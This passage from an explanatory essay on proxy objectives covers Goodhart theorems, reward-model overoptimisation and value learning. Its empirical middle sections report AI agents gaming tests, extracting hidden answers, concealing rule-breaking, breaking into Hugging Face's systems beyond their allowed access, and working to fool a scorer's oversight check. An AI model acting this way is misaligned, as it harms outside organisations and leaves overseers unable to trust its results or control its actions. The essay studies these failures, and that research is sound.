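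Neth's example shows roughly how large the error in the weights must be to do harm. Its frontier is the curve 2^x + 2^y = 20, and true utility is lowest at the two ends, at about 4.25. The proxy 20x + y gives beauty a twentieth of its proper weight, and maximising it leads to the same end as maximising happiness alone, with no beauty. Maximising 10x + y gives a true utility of about 5.05. Maximising 2x + y, which is wrong by a factor of two, gives about 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible.

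There is a general reason for this when both functions are weighted sums of non-negative features. If the relative weights are off by at most a factor of r, maximising the proxy achieves at least 1/r of the best feasible true utility. Theorem 6.1 does not conflict with this guarantee because it allows arbitrarily distorted trade-offs. The theorem supports premise 4 only when designers have little idea how much the features matter, or when value is not a weighted sum of this kind.

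Even a badly weighted tradeoff proxy rarely produces the worst feasible state. It could do so only if that state lay on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but not very natural. In Neth's example, the worst feasible state is (0, 0), and maximising a proxy that rises with both goods would not lead there.

### Proxies that are almost always right

A proxy might also agree with true utility in nearly every state but be badly wrong in a few. Cross and colleagues first consider a world with finitely many states, where both functions score each state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that the two scores differ in at most a fraction β of the states.

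They illustrate this with a railway junction. Two trains approach, and an agent sets a switch for each. Turning a train delays it, and turning both causes a crash.

| Switch setting | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right in three settings out of four, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains. Theorem 4.1 generalises the example. If true utility varies between states and no state has a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β is at least one divided by the number of states. So only a guarantee of perfect agreement rules out catastrophic proxies. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and a single wrong score among them would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

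A designer can make more mistakes without risking catastrophe if people would be fully satisfied with many different outcomes. The same consideration made the lower bound in bits smaller when the outcomes people care about fall into broad categories. By Theorem 4.2, if true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β ≥ (k + 1)/n, where k is the number of perfect states and n is the total number of states. The proxy has to underrate every perfect state, because otherwise an optimiser might choose one of them, and it has to overrate one of the worst states. With a thousand perfect states among a million, that takes 1,001 errors, or about 0.1 percent.

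Theorem 5.1 covers worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The guarantee here is that, for states drawn at random from a fixed probability density, the proxy differs from true utility by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. For every continuous true utility function that reaches both 0 and 1, and for every α and β above zero, some catastrophic proxy still meets this guarantee.

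The proof constructs such a proxy by starting with a copy of true utility and trimming the extremes by less than the tolerance, so that no state scores a full 1. It then adds a thin spike that raises the proxy to 1 at a state where true utility is 0. (A second spike, pointing down to 0 elsewhere, keeps the proxy on the same scale as true utility.) Thinner spikes can make the chance that a random test lands on one as small as the guarantee requires, but the proxy is still highest at the worst possible state.

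A spike takes up very little space when a world can vary in many ways. With ten dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, a spike of radius 0.01 fills about one part in 40 billion billion of the space, so no realistic number of random tests would find it.

### When improving the proxy can never hurt

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe to improve by any amount. They work with *policies*, rules that assign probabilities to an agent's actions in each situation. The value of a policy under a reward function, written J, is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

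J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*: raising one never lowers the other, though it may leave the other unchanged. This is always the case when the two functions are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or when one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

Theorem 1 of "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that if the set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other must be equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities differ from it slightly. A non-trivial, unhackable proxy must therefore rank the policies exactly as true utility does. Limiting the agent to policies that already score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

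Skalse and colleagues introduce the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must make a definite choice of rooms, the two reward functions are unhackable. If it can choose at random, they are not. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, is worth 0.5 under both functions. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true function, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. The theorem holds because probabilities let an agent adjust its behaviour gradually in every direction, and unless two reward functions rank all policies the same way, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

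Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, provided the policies meet one condition. Each policy has a list of numbers that record how often it takes each action in each situation, and these lists must not all lie on a single line. Theorem 2 of the same paper omits this condition, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds it as a correction. The 2026 paper also proves a result similar to Theorem 1 for an agent with the right objective and a slightly wrong model of its environment. Such an agent can also rank a worse policy above a better one, so a perfect specification would not be enough to prevent this kind of error.

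Hackability is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it may seem. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy counts each room as 1. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two together are worth 2.5, so the two functions are hackable. But cleaning all three rooms scores highest on both, so a robot that maximised the proxy would clean the whole house.

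Skalse and colleagues chose this definition because it is useful when training stops partway, at a policy nobody can predict, but they acknowledge that it is conservative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls it particularly strict, and applies it to just two policies, the trained one and a reference, which is enough to establish that training did not make things worse.

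### Existence and likelihood

The main objection to these results is that they show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues grant this, describing the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. The objection is weaker against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose first theorem applies to every proxy that omits a feature. For their result, the uncertainty is whether the world satisfies a condition such as Actual Balance.

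If even one catastrophic proxy can pass a given test, passing the test doesn't prove that a system is safe. Theorem 5.1 applies even to tests much more thorough than anyone could run. But people rarely demand proof of safety from other technologies, and a designer might reasonably go ahead if a catastrophic proxy were extremely improbable.

Defenders of premise 4 can reply that an optimiser, unlike a random test, searches for the states where the proxy is too high. *Embedded Agency* describes optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. This effect can be strong in the Boltzmann optimiser, which Cross and colleagues use as an example. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k·g), where g is the state's proxy score and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose all states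 start out equally likely, a single disastrous state scores 1, and every other state scores 0.9. With a million states, the disaster reaches a probability of one half when k is about 138. With a trillion states, k has to be about 276. The disaster is then a million times rarer, so finding it by random testing takes about a million times as many tests, but the optimiser needs only twice the power.

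The reply also holds when any particular error is improbable. A junction with 40 switches has about 1.1 trillion settings. If each setting had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of mistakenly receiving the top score, there would be about 1,100 such mistakes on average, and the chance of having none would be negligible. Under these assumptions, the optimiser would almost certainly pick a setting with a mistaken top score.

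Maximising a flawed proxy may not lead to disaster. A setting that scores well on the proxy by accident is about as good as a typical setting, so the harm depends on how good typical settings are. The mistake is disastrous if they are close to worthless, as Marklund and colleagues expect, but it might do little harm if they are reasonably good.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because learned functions generalise. A reward model that misjudges one answer tends to misjudge similar answers. Its separate mistakes are therefore fewer but broader, which makes each one easier for both testers and optimisers to find. By contrast, a search that improves its score in small steps has nothing to guide it towards an isolated spike unless it happens to start nearby. The Boltzmann formula leaves out this difficulty, since it gives probability to a state however hard the state is to find.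 A superintelligence might not have to search in small steps, but that is an assumption about its abilities that is not part of the theorems.

Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a *prior*, a probability distribution over the proxies that a given training method might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest a prior that favours simple functions, because there is some evidence that machine learning does so. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The choice of language (formally, a universal Turing machine) can make the probability of any given function almost as high or as low as one likes. A useful prior would therefore need further assumptions about which functions are simple for a particular training process.

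Marklund and colleagues avoid choosing a prior over proxies because their theorem covers every proxy that carries too little information about true utility. But the theorem relies on the doubtful assumption that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises a more general doubt about such models by noting that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including that of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, does not directly address which models would be informative about outcomes as extreme as human extinction. A four-state railway model can show that one error is enough to ruin a maximiser, but estimating how often such errors occur requires evidence about proxies that people have trained and optimised.

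## What optimisation against imperfect rewards has done in real systems

Many researchers have stories about a system that exploited its objective. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They argue that foundation models, large models trained on internet-scale data, have not removed the problem and can make it worse. Anecdotes show that such behaviour occurs in many fields, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, because few people write up the runs in which nothing odd happened. Measuring the effect requires experiments that record both the proxy score and a stand-in for true utility.

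### How far a reward model can be trusted

The most direct experiment would train a language model against a reward model for longer and longer and ask people at each stage whether the answers had improved, but that takes more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a large reward model, the *gold* model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used this model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

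They applied optimisation pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger n means more pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves describe the gold score R:

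R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets the early gains, and β sets how soon they reverse. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

A little algebra shows that, for best-of-n sampling, the gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the value of d at which it peaks, and beyond that point the system is worse than when it started. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so if the peak came at 1,000 answers, the return to the starting level would take about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the return comes at about 2.7 times the peak distance, and training can cover long distances because each step begins from the model that the previous step produced.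 In Neth's terms, optimising somewhat too far causes an ideal loss (a missed gain) well before it causes an actual loss (a result worse than the starting point).

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they reached a higher peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, making its scores less reliable. Independent noise in the proxy could not explain the fall, since it only makes the gains smaller than expected.

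Two later studies support the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a law that relates performance to both KL divergence and the amount of preference data. It accounts for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments and allows performance to level off instead of falling.

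Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges. The main limitation they name is that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want, so the total error in practice could be larger. They also caution that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can. Pan and colleagues cite some evidence from human judges, a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people rated summaries as worse after a model had over-optimised its reward model.

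### Sudden changes in behaviour

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where developers would get little of the warning that a smooth curve provides. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

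In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller neural networks let a car merge from a slip road onto the highway, which briefly slowed the other traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed went up because highway traffic no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the merging car never arrived. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

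As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. Four of the nine proxies included the right considerations with the wrong weights, and true reward fell for only one of these. The other five measured something different from the true objective, left part of it out or covered only part of the road network, and true reward fell for four of them. This pattern fits the theory about which errors matter. Nine proxies, all designed by the researchers, are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a flawed proxy can be harmless over a wide range of capability.

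Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and did not find that the larger model overoptimised more. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This result may differ from the traffic result because the larger traffic networks could carry out a strategy that the smaller ones could not, while both language models could already produce the answers that the reward model scored too highly. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model, so they could not rule out a sudden change at a larger size.

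### Tests that an honest answer fails

Since those experiments, developers have trained language models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often the resulting models pass the check at the expense of the task. It altered the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The models were told to follow the instructions over the tests, so a model that passes has disobeyed its instructions.

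GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, attempted the impossible tasks built from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. It passed 76 percent of them when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9 percent. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value needed to pass. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models in the study cheated less than an older one, so cheating does not necessarily increase with capability.

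A prompt telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the software repairs. Giving the model a way to abandon the task and ask for human help brought the rate on those repairs down to 9 percent. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but it also reduced performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

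These results bear on premise 3, that a capable system maximises the proxy it is given. The models had finished training, and nothing in the experiment updated them to reward a pass, yet they often behaved as if passing were the aim. Researchers worry that systems with frozen parameters might do this. But changing the prompt could take a system from cheating in nearly every case to cheating in almost none, so it was not single-mindedly maximising test results.

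A model that learns to exploit a flawed reward, which is usually called reward hacking, can also start to misbehave in other situations. In Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though the tasks called for neither. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

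That last result suggests that the wider damage came from the model learning to break rules, not from the flawed score alone. The theorems about proxies do not cover this kind of harm, because they consider only what a system does to raise its score. But the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the study does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

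### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating also makes it harder to measure a system's abilities. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In some attempts the model obtained information about hidden tests, and in one it extracted the hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

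| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to complete it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it.

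METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.)

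### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit an identified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a *flag*, data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full abilities of the models, and relied on isolated environments to contain them.

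Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent. These 198 make up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board. The agents had improvised the board through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, which gave them access to production credentials, some internal data and private code.

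Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. They did not submit them, because they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Instead, they put great effort into fooling this check and searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. METR believes that OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the flags would have passed.

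METR concludes that the agents seem to have been motivated more by learning about the scorer than by stealing answers. This reading is supported by the fact that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. On either account, they wanted a passing score rather than to do the exercise it was supposed to measure. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group cheat. This fits Soares's point that understanding what designers intended does not give a system a motive to do it.

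METR's conclusions are limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, could not query the internal research model that drove most of the attack, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required an unusual combination of events, and the impossible tasks clearly contributed to it. But the company also found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. A reward that depended only on the result could not distinguish this kind of success from an honest one. Attempts to probe computer systems outside the task also became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

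Containment was a separate failure. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Better isolation could have kept the same behaviour inside OpenAI, where it would have been more a measurement problem than a safety problem. The incident is therefore good evidence that pursuing a score can lead to real harm, but weaker evidence that a flawed objective is enough to cause it. It also provides little evidence of how bad such harm could get, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer and Hugging Face cut off their access.

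Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such incidents, and reports four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. It found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations.

### When optimising a proxy helps

Optimising against imperfect rewards has also had many successes. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score improved before it declined, so moderate optimisation against an imperfect reward model produced better answers than none. Developers have used reward models to improve summaries, answers to questions and general assistance. Whether a proxy is worth optimising therefore depends on the developer knowing when to stop, and in practice developers have no gold score to monitor.

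Optimising a proxy can even reduce the faults this section describes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in small open models. These included deception, reward hacking and *sycophancy*, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each on a model for about half an hour, and used the scores on three to five safety benchmarks to choose what to try next.

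The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods closed 26 percent of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96 percent for reward hacking, with the other eight faults in between. These methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers did less well, but each had at most eight hours to propose a method and could not refine it after seeing results.

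The score helps to explain this, because it was the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate benchmarks, so a method that neglected any one of them scored poorly. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent, but the geometric mean is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged general ability, and used a second model to check the code before each run. Even so, they detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule.

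This is evidence against the idea that hard optimisation of a proxy must ruin it, but it comes from models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and from faults researchers already knew how to measure. In an earlier Anthropic project, automated researchers cheated in ways nobody had anticipated. From this, the company concluded that designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting is replacing having ideas as the main difficulty. Where no such evaluation exists, people have to judge the work themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure will then concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

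## Inferring preferences from human behaviour and judgements

Value learning, the attempt to deny premise 1, can draw on people's behaviour, such as the routes they drive, or on their judgements, such as which of two answers they prefer. Either way, the system needs a rule for inferring preferences from this evidence, and the evidence cannot fully determine that rule.

### Working backwards from behaviour

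*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises all the reward functions that would make it so.

Many reward functions always fit the same observed behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observations. More plausible candidates can also fit the same behaviour. A commuter who takes the same train every morning may care about arriving early, saving money or having time to read. The lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explain that later methods pick one candidate by adding a secondary objective. Maximum-margin methods, for example, choose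 the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. The other candidates fit the data equally well, so this choice comes from the method.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best. More observation can remove much of the rest. For example, a commuter who keeps taking the train after the fare doubles is probably not trying to save money. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that observing an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments would identify its reward function, apart from harmless changes such as doubling.

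A system may not need the right reward function to do an expert's job. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert by the expert's own unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function. But people want a superintelligence to do things no expert can. Two reward functions can fit everything a commuter does today and still rank plans for redesigning her city differently. If a system able to redesign the city had wrongly concluded that she values time on trains, it might lengthen her journey.

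### Learning from labelled outcomes

People can also tell a system which outcomes are good. Soares considers a system that builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about and takes the action that leads to the highest-rated one. Labelled examples adjust the ratings.

He illustrates one danger with an old parable about a classifier built to spot tanks hidden among trees. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, so it learned to detect brightness, much as the insect classifier learned to look for foliage. It still did well on the pictures they had held back for testing. Similarly, labels on real cases of happiness and suffering don't show whether happiness matters or only human-shaped things that say they are happy. A few labelled examples of smiling robots would settle this, but people would include them only if they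 had already thought of the problem.

Soares therefore wants the system to notice where its data give no guidance, and to ask. But it might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation before it asks whether brains matter, and by then the programmers may have lost interest. A language model trained on human writing could probably order these questions sensibly, so this worry is weaker than it was in 2015. It still applies to questions that people have never written about, and new technology invented by a superintelligence would raise many of those.

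Labels also refer to things in the labeller's model of the world, and the system's model may change. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. The system then develops a better physics in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms, so the system rates the likely outcomes equally, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are hidden somewhere. Soares calls the task of finding what the labels refer to in the new model *ontology identification*. "Person" and "consent" are much harder to locate in a model of physics than carbon is.

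Soares also considers a "do what I mean" design, which would make better use of what a system knows about people. The designer marks part of the world model as the operator and writes rules for extracting that operator's preferences, which the system uses to rate outcomes. The programmers would not have to compose a perfect training set. IRL is one way to build such a system, but Soares thinks that existing forms of it miss part of the problem because they work only with observations. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, tell the operator that all is well, and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who believes the lie may be happier, but few people would choose that outcome if they knew the facts.

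### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

The rules for extracting preferences must allow for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair. The *reward function* R stands for what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's rationality, bias and forgetfulness. A pair is *compatible* with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

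Take someone who always chooses soup over cake. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Reward for soup | Reward for cake | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Soup |
| Anti-rational: picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Soup |
| Indifferent: picks soup whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Soup |

A helper would serve soup if it believed the rational explanation, serve cake if it believed the anti-rational one, and see no reason to do either if it believed the indifferent one. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour. An agent that cannot rule out any reward function has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, for every policy,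 there is some reward function under which it falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The anti-rational explanation looks absurd, and the usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and argue, in three steps, that preferring simple explanations does not exclude this one.

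In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than that behaviour.

Some useless pairs come very close to this minimum. Adding a few lines to a program that reproduces the person's behaviour turns it into an indifferent planner, and adding a few different lines turns it into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Paired with a rational planner, this function implies that people never make mistakes, so a chess player who blunders away a queen must have wanted to lose it.

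A realistic pair needs more information because it has to distinguish people's preferences from their mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to specify the size of this effect, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for hundreds of other biases. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the realistic pair needed only 100 bits more than a useless one, it would start out about 10^30 times less probable, and no observed behaviour could change that ratio because both pairs predict all of it.

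Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that a realistic pair is more complex. In support, they observe that cultures, individuals and even the same person at different times disagree about what counts as rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple theory of human error.

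Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would not be enough to identify the realistic pair. Suppose the planner is reversed, so that it pursues the opposite of its reward function, and every sign in the reward function is changed too. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, but a system that used it would maximise what people want to avoid. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, and neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

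### Assumptions about human error

People still infer one another's preferences all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they have not learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, since they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The theorem does not rule out value learning that starts from such assumptions. The practical questions are how many of them a system needs and how much harm a wrong one does.

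The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, on which people choose an option with a probability that increases exponentially with its value. For two options, this gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(c(r(A) − r(B))),

where c measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With c equal to 1, it is the rule that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, so RLHF already has a planner built into it. Human choices determine only the product of c and the difference in reward. If c could be negative, they would not even show which option is better. Assuming that c is positive, meaning that people choose the better option more often than not, is enough to exclude the reversed explanation within this small family.

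That assumption is false for some choices. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit accepts nine of every ten cigarettes offered. With c equal to 1, a learner infers that accepting is worth 2.2 units (the natural logarithm of 9) more to the smoker than refusing, and each further cigarette accepted strengthens that inference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that noisy rationality can fail in this way, because human errors are systematic and do not average out.

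A learner can also rank every option correctly but misjudge how much each choice matters. For example, a person may choose meals carefully, with c at 2, and pensions carelessly, with c at 0.2. If the better meal is worth 1 unit more than the alternative and the better pension 5 units more, the person picks the better meal 88 percent of the time and the better pension 73 percent. A learner that assumes c is 1 for both infers differences of 2 and 1, so it treats the meal as twice as important when the pension is five times as important. Its relative weights are wrong by a factor of ten. When utility is a weighted sum of non-negative features, a maximiser with weights this wrong is guaranteed only a tenth of the best feasible true utility.

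Evans and colleagues address these errors by inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. This could explain the smoker's behaviour without implying a considered wish to smoke. But each bias needs its own model, and a bias that nobody has identified will still look like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a more flexible method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts its planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. Noisy rationality then acts as the normative assumption, but a planner flexible enough to explain any behaviour leaves the reward function undetermined again.

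Other kinds of evidence can help, such as the smoker buying nicotine patches, asking friends to hide the cigarettes or saying outright that smoking is a mistake. But testimony helps only if the learner assumes that people's statements about their wants tend to be true. What people say is also behaviour, and the theorem already applies to a learner that knows everything a person would say in every situation.

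The theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence from inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he would. She makes the same choice either way, but the calculation behind it differs, so someone who could inspect that calculation could tell which she wanted. They would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards, money and Bob, which is the problem of ontology identification again, in a person instead of a machine.

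Pretraining may provide normative assumptions with less effort. Human writing is full of remarks about people's mistakes, regrets and weaknesses of will, and a language model trained on it learns to tell a lapse from a preference roughly as people do. The designer could then simply assume that whatever people generally regard as a mistake is one. This is probably the best practical reply to the theorem, because designers no longer have to list the biases themselves. But general opinion about what counts as a mistake is itself a proxy. It varies between cultures, and it overlooks some biases, since psychologists discovered many of them only recently.

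### Preferences that change

The work discussed so far assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are sincere, and the assistant has to decide which should take precedence.

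In their model, the person has a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate things, including beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. A designer must then choose which reward function to use to score each step. It could be the one the person has at the start, at the time of the step or at the end.

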